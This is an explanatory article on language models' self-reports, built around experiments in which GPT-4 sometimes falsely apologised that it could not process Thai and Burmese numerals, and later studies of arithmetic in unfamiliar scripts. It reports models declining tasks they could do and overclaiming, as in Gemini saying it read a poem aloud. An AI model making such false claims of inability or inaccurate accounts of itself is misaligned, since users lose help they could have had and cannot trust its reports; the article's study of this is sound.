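# Why language models misjudge their own abilities, and the case of the numerals GPT-4 said it could not read

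## What does it mean for a language model to describe its own abilities?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them about almost anything, including their own abilities, such as whether they can read a scanned letter or know Burmese. The model answers these questions as fluently as any others, but some of its answers are wrong. In 2023, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-4 sometimes apologised for being unable to process Thai and Burmese numerals, although it more often answered correctly in those numerals.

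A model's description of its own abilities is a kind of self-report, which Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, define as a model's statement about its "own nature, inner workings, or behaviour". Anyone can check a self-report about an ability by setting the model the task. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) judges self-reports only by whether they agree with what the model observably does. This standard applies to a report whether it came from some access to the model's internal states, a cue in the prompt, or general knowledge of how language models behave. Researchers can therefore test whether "I cannot read this" is true without first settling whether a model can introspect.

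### How a chat model produces a reply

A language model reads and writes units of text called tokens. A token is often a short word, a piece of a longer word or a few digits. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it uses those scores to choose the next one. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, as Raschka explains in *Autoregressive text generation*. This loop ends when the model produces a special token that means "stop". The text that goes in is called the prompt, and the text that the loop adds is called the completion.

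*Language and Capabilities*, a set of experiments on GPT-4 from a 2023 training programme for AI safety researchers, illustrates this process with arithmetic. GPT-4 answered 23 × 78 by producing the tokens "179" and "4", then the stop token, which gave the correct answer, 1794. For 723 × 878 it wrote 634014 instead of 634794. The first token, "634", was right, but the next was wrong. The same procedure produced both answers, and nothing in either one showed whether it was correct. When also instructed to think step by step, GPT-4 wrote out its working and got the harder problem right, because each intermediate result was now part of the text on which later tokens depended.

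Developers have since built that habit into the models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, uses "reasoning systems" to mean models that write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before the final answer. GPT-4 did this only if the prompt asked for it.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each token. At temperature 0, the software always chooses the token with the highest score, so repeating a prompt should produce much the same completion. At higher temperatures, it sometimes chooses less likely tokens. The effect on measured ability can be large. *Language and Capabilities* ran the same 400 multiplication problems three times at temperature 1. GPT-4 solved 63% on the first run, but 73% on at least one of the three runs. Either figure could be an honest answer to how many such problems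 GPT-4 can solve.

The scores come from training, which has two main stages. In pre-training, developers train the model to predict what comes next in a very large collection of documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* gives two versions of the small model Ministral-3-8B the same message, from someone who feels overwhelmed with work and wants to know what to do. The base version continues the message like any other text, since nothing indicates that this is a conversation. *Language and Capabilities* found that the base version of GPT-4 also depended on context. A question that began "Could ya tell me" sometimes led to a long fictional dialogue without an answer, while the same question addressed to a "Computer" got correct answers more consistently. A base model predicts likely text, and in the documents it learned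 from, a correct answer is less likely to follow a casual question.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant by training it further on example replies, and then on ratings that reward some replies and penalise others. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a base model has learned to simulate many characters, and that post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, the "I" in "I cannot read this" refers to something like a character in a story, and a statement that suits the character may not be true of the program that writes it. The paper presents this view as a model supported by several kinds of evidence, and the account of token-by-token generation above does not depend on it.

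A reply also depends on the system prompt, a block of text that whoever runs the chatbot can place ahead of the user's message. System prompts can be long and detailed, but the GPT-4 experiments used the one-line default, "You are a helpful assistant". If a system prompt describes what the chatbot can do, a self-report may simply repeat that description.

### What lies behind "I cannot read this"

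A language model generates a sentence about its own limits the same way it generates a sentence about the weather. No separate step tests the ability and feeds the result into the text. If a completion opens with an apology, the model has written no attempt before it, and may have produced the apology only because apologies are a likely continuation after unfamiliar symbols. A reasoning model could successfully convert the digits in its chain of thought and then answer the question, but it won't necessarily try before stating that it can't.

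Training may well bring a language model's statements about its abilities into some agreement with what it can do, but only measurement can show how much. The mechanism that produces these statements doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. When a human translator says "I can't read Burmese", the listener assumes that the translator has looked at the page, but assuming the same of a language model requires evidence.

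Comșa and Shanahan give an example of a failed self-report. They asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its own temperature, a setting that it did have, with a range from 0 to 2. In most cases the model answered that it had no temperature, and the reply they print adds that "traditional language models" do. In some other cases it answered as if the question were about body temperature.

Where the self-report concerns an ability, it can go wrong in two directions. A model makes a false claim of inability if it states that it cannot do something which tests show it can do. It makes an overclaim if it states or implies that it can do something which it cannot. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a set of tests of models' cognitive capabilities, catches both. The model first answers a question. In a separate dialogue, where its earlier answer can't influence it, the model sees the question again and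 judges whether it can answer correctly. The judgement counts as accurate if the model predicted "yes" and got the question right, or predicted "no" and got it wrong. A "no" beside a right answer is a false claim of inability, and a "yes" beside a wrong one is an overclaim. (Other researchers ask for a probability instead of a yes or no, which allows finer measurement.)

Models can overclaim even about ordinary activities. When Comșa and Shanahan had Gemini Pro 1.5 write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process, the model reported that it had "read the poem aloud several times" and adjusted the wording until it felt right. It had no means of reading anything aloud. They attribute the report to mimicry of the many accounts in the training data of how people write.

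The two errors require different evidence. A handful of correct answers is enough to refute "I cannot do this at all". To establish an overclaim, a tester has to show that the model fails, and the failure may be caused by the question rather than a lack of ability. Some uses of "I can't" are neither error. A chatbot that writes "I can't help with that" when asked for a stolen password is usually following a rule, not describing its skill.

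### Stating, doing and being able

When a model fails, the problem may lie in the question, because "can" has more than one meaning. It can refer to what a model states it can do, what it does when simply asked, or what it could do with the best prompt anyone might find. People often mix up these meanings, which causes much of the confusion about models' abilities.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks that a person or system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Those conditions include how testers draw out a model's abilities, which they call elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report the abilities of AI, argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation method is really a claim about one testing configuration. The British government's AI Security Institute,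 in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, lists the usual methods: prompts that break a task into parts, access to tools such as a programming language, several attempts from which the tester keeps the best, and having copies of a model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

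Rewording a question changes whether a model gets it right, even without tools or clever prompting. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, generated rewordings with the same meaning, and tested 13 models on all of them. They removed randomness from the choice of tokens, so that only the wording could make a difference. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but results on individual questions varied much more. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems in their original wording, yet on 15% of the problems it was right under some wordings and wrong under others.

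For each model they therefore report accuracy on the original wording, the share of questions it answers correctly under at least one wording, and the share it answers correctly under every wording. The gaps are wide, and in some cases a model could answer another 30% of the questions if they were worded the right way. That figure may partly reflect luck, since more attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly, particularly when a question has few plausible answers. A lucky guess is much less likely when the answer is a six-digit product.

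This matters for judging a self-report because "I cannot do this" rarely specifies the conditions. Suppose a model fails on a bare question but succeeds when the prompt includes a worked example. Its "I cannot" correctly predicted failure on the bare question but understated what the model could do. "I often get this wrong" would have been accurate on both counts. A claim of inability is most clearly false when the model succeeds, without special help, on the same kind of prompt that produced the claim.

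### What it takes to read a numeral

A numeral script is a set of written digits. English uses the Hindu-Arabic digits, 0 to 9, which some authors call Arabic numerals. Burmese, Thai and Devanagari (the script of Hindi and Nepali) each have ten digits of their own, and they combine them in exactly the same way, with places for units, tens, hundreds and so on. Only the shapes differ. Here is one multiplication in Hindu-Arabic and in Burmese digits:

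373 × 323 = 120,479

၃၇၃ × ၃၂၃ = ၁၂၀၄၇၉

A reader who has never seen Burmese can work out from these two lines that ၃ is 3, ၇ is 7 and ၂ is 2. With a chart of all ten digits, they could convert any Burmese numbers to familiar digits, multiply them on paper and convert the result back.

The two lines differ more for a language model than for a person with a chart. *Language and Capabilities* reports that GPT-4 received a three-digit number such as 373 as one token, while a three-digit number in any of the other scripts it examined was six tokens. Answers in Hindu-Arabic digits were nearly always two tokens long, while answers in other scripts were often 12 or 15. The model therefore has to assemble ၁၂၀၄၇၉ from many small fragments, and it could get any of them wrong.

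"Reading" such a numeral may mean recognising its script, converting its digits into Hindu-Arabic ones, or calculating with it. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tests these abilities separately and shows that a model can have one without another. Meta's Llama 3.3 named the Burmese script correctly every time but converted none of the Burmese numbers in the test correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had a perfect score for Burmese on both tasks. Calculation is a further ability, since GPT-4 could recognise the digits in 723 × 878 but still got the product wrong.

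A model that has all the separate skills can't always combine them, either. A person can convert, multiply and convert back silently, and write down only the result. *Language and Capabilities* set out to test whether GPT-4 could do the same, because it might be unable to complete the steps without writing them out.

When a model apologizes for being "unable to process" a numeral system, it is unclear which of these abilities it lacks. If it then multiplies two numbers incorrectly, that is only weak evidence for the apology, because it may have read every digit correctly and multiplied badly. A correct answer is much stronger evidence against the apology, because a model that receives ၃၇၃ × ၃၂၃ and answers ၁၂၀၄၇၉ has read the digits in any useful sense.

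## What happened when GPT-4 was given Thai and Burmese numerals?

Ethan Edwards ran the experiments in which GPT-4 apologised, and published them in *Language and Capabilities* on the forum LessWrong on 4 April 2024. Edwards had begun them the summer before at the training programme MATS, when GPT-4 was the most advanced model open to the public. Edwards wanted to learn whether GPT-4's skill at arithmetic depended on the familiar digits 0 to 9 or carried over to other ways of writing numbers. The apologies were incidental and take up two sentences of a long post.

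### Bare sums in nine kinds of numeral

Each prompt in the first experiment contained only a multiplication, such as 373x323 or, in Persian digits, ۳۷۳*۳۲۳, so only the numerals could suggest a language. The multiplication sign might also have cultural associations, so Edwards tried an asterisk, the letter x and a raised dot, all at temperature 0.

GPT-4 was tested on nine kinds of numerals. Six were scripts with ten digits each: Hindu-Arabic, Persian, Bengali, Devanagari, Burmese and Thai. The others were Roman numerals, everyday Chinese numerals, and a more elaborate set of Chinese characters used in financial documents. GPT-4 got 168 three-digit problems in each. (Edwards also mentions "several dozen" problems, so the 168 may be 56 different sums with three signs each.) A program searched every completion for the right product and accepted it in any kind of numeral, so a Hindu-Arabic answer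 to a question in Thai digits got full credit.

To distinguish misread digits from multiplication errors, Edwards first checked that GPT-4 could do each step of converting and multiplying separately, then gave it multiplications of one- and two-digit numbers. GPT-4 got them all right except for a few scattered problems with two two-digit numbers. It could hardly have done so without knowing the digits. Answers in any script counted, so this is better evidence that GPT-4 could read Thai and Burmese numerals than that it could write them.

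Edwards expected accuracy on the three-digit problems to rise with the amount of training text in each kind of numeral. Hindu-Arabic digits would come first, then Chinese and Roman numerals, then Devanagari and Bengali, then Persian, and finally Burmese and Thai. The results did not follow this order. GPT-4 did better with Persian digits than with Hindu-Arabic ones, surprisingly well with Roman numerals, and far better with the financial Chinese characters than with the everyday ones. Edwards then read the completions to find out why.

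### Answers to some sums, apologies for others

For most kinds of numeral, GPT-4 had a habitual form of reply, which *Language and Capabilities* describes as follows.

| Numerals in the prompt | Usual reply |
|---|---|
| Hindu-Arabic | Varied, often just the answer |
| Persian | An English sentence with Hindu-Arabic digits: "The product of x and y is z" |
| Bengali | A sentence restating the problem, mostly in Bengali words and digits |
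| Everyday Chinese | A Chinese sentence restating the problem in Chinese numerals |
| Financial Chinese | The same, with the numbers repeated in Hindu-Arabic digits |
| Roman | An English sentence, with each number repeated in Hindu-Arabic digits |
| Thai and Burmese | No usual form |

When given Thai or Burmese digits, GPT-4 sometimes wrote the English sentence it used for Persian, and sometimes replied in Thai or Burmese with the matching digits. At other times it apologized at length and said it could not process this numeral system. Edwards calls that claim false, because GPT-4 more often gave correct answers in those same numerals, and adds that "GPT is bad at explicit assessments of its own capabilities".

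The prompts that drew these different replies were identical except for the numbers to be multiplied. At temperature 0, chance can explain little of the difference, so something about the particular numbers must have affected whether GPT-4 answered or apologized. But the apology was about the whole numeral system, and GPT-4 could process Burmese numerals in the next prompt, where it multiplied two of them correctly and wrote the product in Burmese. An unfamiliar digit is unlikely to have caused the apologies, since there are only ten digits and GPT-4 had just solved the smaller problems with hardly a mistake.

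Edwards also found that how often GPT-4 gave each kind of reply to Thai and Burmese prompts depended on whether the multiplication sign was an asterisk, an x or a dot, even though the choice of sign doesn't make a Thai digit any harder to read.

GPT-4 also declined to answer some of the Roman-numeral problems, but for a different reason. In these problems the multiplication sign was the letter x, as in CCCLXXIIIxDCCCLXXVIII. X is also the Roman numeral for ten, and GPT-4 treated the whole string as one number and said it wasn't a valid numeral. It had misunderstood the question, but it was right that no Roman number has that form. With the other signs it answered normally. A user could work out from this response what had gone wrong and change the sign. The Thai apology would only have misled them, because GPT-4 could in fact read Thai digits.

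Something similar happened in a later experiment whose prompts included instructions in words. In an early trial, many replies in Chinese declined to do any mathematics and instead discussed the translation of "product" in the sense of something for sale. Edwards changed the phrase with help from native speakers. Scoring those replies as arithmetic failures would have measured the quality of the translation.

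### Why Persian digits beat Hindu-Arabic ones

GPT-4 did better with Persian digits because those prompts more reliably led it to restate the problem before answering. Its replies to them contained no Persian. It nearly always converted the numbers to Hindu-Arabic digits and wrote an English sentence that repeated the problem and then gave the answer. When the prompt was already in Hindu-Arabic digits, it often wrote only the answer. Edwards sorted the replies by form and found that those that restated the problem were right more often.

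The same habit helps explain the gap between the two kinds of Chinese numeral. Edwards prints one reply for each kind, both to the problem 767 × 878. When the problem was written in financial characters, GPT-4 repeated both numbers in Hindu-Arabic digits and correctly answered 673,426. When it was written in everyday characters, GPT-4 restated the problem without converting the numbers and incorrectly answered 672,666.

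It is odd that restating a problem helps, because "The product of 323 and 378 is" contains no working and both numbers are already in the prompt, where the model can use them at every step. Edwards tested the effect with three prompts in Hindu-Arabic digits. The first put the equation at the end of the prompt and had GPT-4 write only the answer. The second had GPT-4 write the equation and then the answer. The third had it write the two numbers and the answer, separated only by ellipses. GPT-4 did best when it wrote the equation and worst when it wrote the answer alone. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, showed much the same ordering on a smaller set of problems.

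The differences in this controlled test were consistent but small, smaller than the first experiment had suggested. That may be because all three prompts contained instructions in words, which the bare sums lacked. Edwards tentatively suggests that the effect occurs because chat models receive a special marker between the user's text and the assistant's, and training has taught them to rely more on what comes after it.

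A longer reply is not enough to produce the gain. When Edwards had GPT-4 place the numbers among random words, as in "tree ocean sky fire 2 germany 3 toolshed 6", it did significantly worse than when it gave the answer alone. GPT-4 also did worse with an invented language than with real ones. The prompt for the invented language defined one nonsense sentence as meaning "The product of 2 and 3 is 6". But GPT-4 did equally well when it inserted the two numbers at any of several points in the text of "The Star-Spangled Banner". Several English phrasings of the ordinary instruction gave nearly identical results, and so did one prompt that was half Croatian and half Polish because of a copying mistake.

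Post-training seems to have strengthened GPT-4's habit of switching to English and Hindu-Arabic digits. Edwards ran some of the same problems on the base model, which mostly repeated the numbers or produced gibberish. Occasionally it converted unfamiliar numerals into Hindu-Arabic ones, though not always accurately. Edwards therefore concludes that the tendency existed before post-training, but leaves open whether OpenAI's training rewarded the habit because it improved accuracy or reinforced it by accident.

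### What happened once the reply had a fixed format

In the first experiment, the form of GPT-4's replies had varied as well as the numerals, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the numerals. Edwards therefore specified the form of the reply: "Answer in the following format 'The product of 2 and 3 is 6'", followed by the problem. He tested every combination of ten instruction languages and six digit scripts, so one prompt might have Chinese words around Devanagari digits. He used Roman and Chinese numerals only in the first experiment. The replies became much more uniform, and Edwards mentions no further apologies about numerals.

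Even so, GPT-4 did far better on some odd combinations, such as Bengali digits with Thai instructions and Devanagari digits with Persian instructions, than on similar ones. In these cases it had often ignored part of the instruction and answered in Hindu-Arabic digits. Edwards supposes that it had too many unfamiliar things to handle at once and dropped one, which happened to make the sum easier.

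Edwards then separated the replies by the digits they contained. Where GPT-4 had written both the problem and the answer in Hindu-Arabic digits, it was right about 35% of the time, whatever the language of the instructions and whatever the script of the question, apart from a few combinations with too few replies to judge. Where it had answered in the script of the prompt, the scripts differed greatly. It was still at its best in Hindu-Arabic digits, worse but adequate in Bengali, Devanagari and Persian, and, in Edwards's word, "abysmal" in Burmese and Thai. (The 35% applies only to this set of problems. On a later set, the same format with Hindu-Arabic digits gave about 63%.)

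These results suggest that GPT-4 had trouble writing the answer in Thai or Burmese digits. If it had been bad at reading them, it would have made errors when converting the problem to Hindu-Arabic numerals, and its accuracy would have stayed low. The evidence would be stronger if Edwards had stated how many Thai and Burmese replies used Hindu-Arabic numerals, since there may have been only a few.

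A test with Bengali digits supports this reading. Edwards gave GPT-4 the problem in Bengali and told it which digits to use when restating the problem and which to use for the answer. The script of the answer made a large difference, and the script of the restated problem made a smaller one. When the answer had to be in Bengali, restating the problem in Hindu-Arabic digits even made GPT-4 do worse. Edwards guesses that GPT-4 was using the Bengali numbers earlier in its reply as a reference for writing the Bengali answer.

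In another test, GPT-4 had to give each answer twice, in Hindu-Arabic digits and in the script of the question. Its answers in the question's script were more accurate when it wrote the Hindu-Arabic version first. GPT-4 apparently needed to write the number in familiar digits before it could copy it into unfamiliar ones, whereas a person can convert silently. This answers the question Edwards began with, at least for GPT-4 without a chain of thought.

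The mistakes look like failures of multiplication rather than reading. In wrong answers written in Hindu-Arabic digits, the error was usually in the fourth digit, the fifth or both. The sixth was almost never wrong. A model can find that digit from the last digits of the two numbers alone (3 × 8 is 24, so 373 × 878 must end in 4), but a model that often misread its input would get it wrong too. GPT-4's answer to that problem in Roman numerals was 327,394 instead of 327,494. Edwards reports that the pattern held across the numeral systems.

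It is less clear why GPT-4 had more trouble writing Thai and Burmese numerals than Bengali ones. The number of tokens can't be the reason, because a three-digit number took the same number in all three scripts. Edwards suspects that the training data contained fewer Thai and Burmese numerals, or fewer sums written in them, but calls all such explanations hunches.

### Abilities that the form of the reply can hide

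GPT-4 did worse on the plainest prompt, a sum in the most familiar digits, than on an apparently harder prompt in Persian, which happened to draw a more helpful form of reply. Results from the plainest prompt alone would therefore have underestimated GPT-4's ability. *Language and Capabilities* warns that if an obscure language or notation can raise a model's performance for reasons nobody foresaw, a tester who uses only ordinary prompts may miss some of its abilities. Edwards doesn't press the point far, and guesses that the cases that matter are "very few, possibly none at all".

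GPT-4 had a good method for unfamiliar numerals: it could convert the problem to Hindu-Arabic digits, solve it, and convert the result back to the original script. Edwards argues that a model aiming for consistent accuracy would have done this for every prompt, but GPT-4 did it only in response to certain prompts. It did not use the method at will or explain it. GPT-4 converted the digits in some Thai and Burmese prompts and answered in English, but it apologized and said it could not process others that differed only in their numbers.

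A restated problem in brackets looks like a courtesy to the user, but it also made the answer more likely to be right. Edwards worries that training might reward a model for adding more and more of these aids to its replies, where readers would take them for matters of style. The experiments don't show that this happened, but they do show that a phrase can help a model without looking like reasoning. A tester who asks for only the answer may therefore be removing part of the ability being tested.

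### How much the apologies prove

The main weakness of the case is that Edwards gives no count of the apologies, which could have been a few replies among hundreds or a sizeable share. Edwards reports that correct answers in Thai and Burmese numerals came more frequently than apologies, and such answers were scarce in the later experiment. If they were as scarce in the first one, the apologies must have been even scarcer. But this is weak evidence, because the two experiments used different prompts and "more frequently" seems to be an impression from reading the completions.

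The experiments also covered only one model and one kind of task, with a single default system prompt. They can't show how often chat models in general falsely say they can't do something, or whether GPT-4 did so as readily on other subjects. Edwards's conclusion that GPT is bad at assessing its capabilities fairly describes these replies. But Edwards didn't test how GPT-4 judged its own ability across many tasks, which would be necessary to support a general claim about the model.

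One could defend GPT-4's apology as useful to the user, even though its explanation was bad. GPT-4 was weak at three-digit products in these scripts, so a user who read the apology and used a calculator would have been better off than one who trusted a wrong product in Burmese digits. One could even read "unable to process" loosely, as "unable to calculate reliably with".

But GPT-4 had calculated reliably with these numerals in the one- and two-digit problems. The explanation was therefore false even on the loose reading, and even for a problem that GPT-4 would have got wrong. It was also misleading, because someone who believed it would not ask GPT-4 to read a price or convert a date in Thai digits, which are both much easier than multiplying 767 by 878. An accurate apology would have mentioned the multiplication, since GPT-4 often got three-digit products wrong even in Hindu-Arabic digits,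 the numerals it had the least trouble with.

GPT-4 could multiply three-digit numbers if it was allowed to write out its working. In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, Bob (2023) taught it to do so as one might teach a person, using a prompt with a refresher on one-digit products and worked examples, though the same prompt failed with four-digit numbers. The numeral experiments deliberately prevented GPT-4 from writing out its working, so the weakness at multiplication that might excuse its apology was itself partly due to the test conditions.

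Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment and published a count of such apologies, for GPT-4 or any later model. The closest later test, by Reddy and colleagues, covers far more scripts but measures whether the answers are right, not how often a model responds that it cannot read the question.

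## How well do language models read and calculate with unfamiliar numerals?

Reddy and colleagues made the most thorough measurements, testing nine models on 20 numeral scripts besides the Hindu-Arabic one. Five of the models were small and did poorly, so the researchers concentrated on the other four, all from 2024 or 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.3.

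The test starts from 336 problems in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers of one to eight digits, some of them decimals. Reddy and colleagues rewrote each problem in every script, changing only the digits. They used words such as "plus" instead of signs because they could not find standard signs for many of the scripts. Using words also avoids the confusion that the letter x caused among GPT-4's Roman numerals.

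### Naming a script and converting its digits

Before testing arithmetic, the researchers showed each model 30 problems in each script and asked it only to name the script. They also asked it to convert 30 numbers in each script into Hindu-Arabic digits, and counted a conversion as correct only if the whole number matched.

All four large models converted every number in ten of the 20 scripts, and Thai was one of the ten. Burmese divided them.

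| Model | Named the Burmese script | Converted Burmese numbers | Converted Thai numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 43% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Any of these models would therefore have been wrong to say that it could not read Thai numerals. If they had said the same about Burmese numerals, Claude and GPT-4o would have been wrong, Gemini would have been exaggerating and Llama, on these figures, would have been right.

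Llama's zero is strange, though, because Llama 3.1 8B, an older and much smaller model from the same company, converted 67% of the same Burmese numbers. The 67% may also be wrong, because the published tables give Llama 3.1 identical scores for naming and converting in all 20 scripts, which looks like a copying error. I would want the test repeated before relying on either number.

Models were mostly better at converting a script's digits when they could name the script. The clearest failure was with Osmanya, a script for Somali, which several models mistook for Osage, the script of a Native American language. Claude named Osmanya correctly 7% of the time and converted 7% of its numbers. Reddy and colleagues infer that most conversion errors begin when a model fails to recognise the script. That can't be the whole explanation, since Llama named Burmese but failed to convert its numbers, and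 Gemini converted every Persian number but named the script only 83% of the time.

Rarity in the training data does little to stop models from converting numerals. The researchers sampled 500,000 documents from each of four large collections of training text and found essentially no Balinese digits, yet three of the models converted every Balinese number and Gemini converted 97%. A model may need little more than a chart of the ten digits, such as those in lists of computer characters.

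### Calculating in another script

The models were prompted to answer each arithmetic question with only the result, in the same script as the question. Accuracy fell by about 66–87% on average when the numbers were not in Hindu-Arabic digits, and Gemini did worst.

Telling the models which script the numerals were in made no noticeable difference, as expected, since the models can already name it. Translating "plus" or "divided by" into a language that uses the script helped considerably. The best prompt was entirely in that language and included a table matching each digit to its Hindu-Arabic equivalent.

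To separate these influences, Reddy and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a problem changes the odds of a correct answer when the other features stay the same. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a language model that gets 80% of problems right has odds of 4 to 1. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a feature's coefficient in the regression gives the factor by which that feature multiplies the odds.

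Thai has a coefficient of −2.233, which means the odds of a correct answer are about 11% of those with Hindu-Arabic digits. A model that was right 80% of the time with Hindu-Arabic digits (odds of 4) would be right about 30% of the time with Thai numerals (odds of about 0.43). The coefficient for Burmese is almost the same, at −2.335.

The prompt with the digit table has a coefficient of 0.581 and multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would bring the 30% up to about 43%. Some of that gain comes from the language of the prompt. A prompt in the same language without the table multiplies the odds by about 1.3, so the table itself contributes a factor of about 1.4. Reddy and colleagues conclude that better prompts can "greatly narrow this gap", but by these estimates most of it would remain. (The regression leaves out Gemini and five of the scripts, because their scores were too low to give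 usable estimates.)

Thai and Burmese do not stand out in the newer models as they did with GPT-4. The penalty for Thai is about the same as for Bengali, and the penalties for Tamil and Chinese are much larger. The Chinese problems used characters for "hundred" and "ten thousand" instead of a row of digits, which may have made them harder. The amount of training text does not predict the penalties well either. Devanagari made up 9.1% of the digits in the sampled documents and Kannada only 0.2%, but their coefficients are nearly equal.

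### Why a wrong answer may not be a reading error

If GPT-4o could convert every Thai number, its errors in Thai arithmetic can't have come mainly from failing to recognise the digits. It also had to calculate without written working and give the result in Thai digits. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a right answer in Hindu-Arabic digits was marked wrong, whereas the earlier GPT-4 experiments accepted an answer in any script.

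This rule can greatly affect scores. *KhatianDoc* (2026), a test of how well models extract information from Bengali land records, also used exact matching. GPT-4o Mini wrote Western digits on 97 of 107 documents, although the prompt used Bengali ones, and the scoring marked those values wrong even where the number was right. If the larger GPT-4o did the same, its arithmetic scores would understate how often it got the right number. Reddy and colleagues do not report how many answers in their script test were correct numbers in the wrong digits.

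A companion experiment did examine the form of the answer. It kept the Hindu-Arabic digits and changed only the punctuation, so that 922,436.38, for example, became 922.436,38, as in much of Europe. Most models did almost as well as with unpunctuated numbers when they could answer in any format. They did worse when they had to use the question's format, but improved greatly when the prompt included two worked examples. In a separate regression, exchanging the comma and the point cut the odds of a correct answer to about a tenth of what they were, much the same as writing the problem in Thai. Since these models can read Hindu-Arabic digits, a drop this large does not by itself show that a model cannot read the numerals in a problem.

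A model's internal activity can also contain more information about a number than its answers show. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of several models as they processed pairs of numerals. The classifier ranked the numerals correctly more than 90% of the time. When asked directly, the models were correct only 50–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

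### How much token fragmentation matters

One possible reason for the difficulty is that the software dividing text into tokens breaks unfamiliar scripts into very small pieces. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) reports that Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English for a similar number of characters. If the vocabulary has no token for a character, the software may represent it by the bytes that store it. A Chinese character takes three bytes, while a Latin letter takes one.

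Hindu-Arabic digits get much better treatment. Arcee's Trinity Large, for example, receives long numbers in groups of three counted from the right, so that 1234567 becomes 1, 234 and 567. The last group therefore always holds the hundreds, tens and units, and the one before it always holds the thousands. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the developers chose this method because earlier research found that it improves arithmetic.

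Fragmentation does measurably reduce accuracy. In the regression by Reddy and colleagues, each additional token per digit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.82. GPT-4 used about 1.7 more tokens per digit for the other scripts than for Hindu-Arabic. If the estimate applied to GPT-4, that difference would lower its odds by a little over a quarter. The Thai script lowers the odds of a correct answer by almost nine tenths even when the number of tokens per digit stays the same.

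*Language and Capabilities* found that token counts can't explain why GPT-4's results varied among those other scripts, since the counts were the same for all of them. Token counts might still explain part of the gap between Hindu-Arabic digits and the rest.

Gemini's poor results are weak evidence for a larger effect of tokenization. Gemini was the only one of the four large models to receive every digit as a separate token, but the small model Qwen3 4B also receives digits one at a time, and its best scores in the punctuation experiment were comparable to those of the large models. Reddy and colleagues also say that single-digit tokens cannot fully account for Gemini's performance.

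Research on names suggests the same. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) examined how well models match a name in Devanagari with the same name in Latin letters. Automatically converting the Devanagari into Latin letters reduced the number of tokens but did not reliably improve matching, while using the Latin spelling that people actually use helped. Familiarity with the written form seems to have mattered more than the number of tokens.

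### What the models could accurately have said

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o could accurately have said: "I can read Thai and Burmese numerals, but I often make mistakes when I calculate with them and answer in the same script without showing my working." Gemini 2.5 Pro could accurately have said that it reads Thai numerals well, misreads more than half of Burmese numbers, and is unreliable at arithmetic in either script. Llama 3.3 could have said that it reads Thai numerals and recognises Burmese ones but cannot convert them, if its conversion score of zero is genuine. It would also have needed to warn about its arithmetic in Thai.

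The scores don't show whether the models gave wrong numbers or declined to answer, because exact matching marks both as incorrect. Reddy and colleagues sorted the errors in the punctuation experiment by type, including a category for replies with no valid answer, but they published no such breakdown for the scripts.

### Number systems that a model has to work out

Number words can be harder than digits, because languages differ in how they combine them. In Drehu, a language of New Caledonia, 31 is *caatr nge caako*, which means (1 × 20) + (1 + 10), and nothing in the phrase marks the multiplication. In *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models*, Bhattacharya, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-mini and a small DeepSeek model on puzzles from competitions for secondary school students. The puzzles covered ten such number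 systems. They replaced the real words with invented ones so that a model could not answer from memory.

Both models struggled when the operations were implicit, as they are in ordinary speech. When the researchers inserted familiar signs such as + and ×, performance improved greatly, and o1-mini solved nearly every puzzle in the version that used single letters for the number words. Unfamiliar symbols for the same operations did not reliably help. The unusual bases were not the obstacle, since o1-mini and GPT-4o solved all of the simpler puzzles that varied only the base, from 4 to 19.

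It would therefore have been accurate to describe o1-mini as able to calculate in an unfamiliar number system when the operations are marked, but often unable to work out the operations for itself. A claim that it can't handle numbers in base 20 would have been false. The study is small, with ten puzzles and five attempts at each, but the difference between marked and unmarked operations is large.

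Newer models have largely overcome this weakness. Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, invented six systems of number words, gave models a few dozen examples of each, and asked for the words for 500 other numbers below a million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly, and when told to write a program that generated the words, it got almost none completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, released eight months later, made no errors in four of the systems. Its apparent errors in the other two led the researchers to a bug in their answer key, which had applied a special rule for the number one to every multiplier that began with the digit 1. They concluded that Opus had effectively solved the task.

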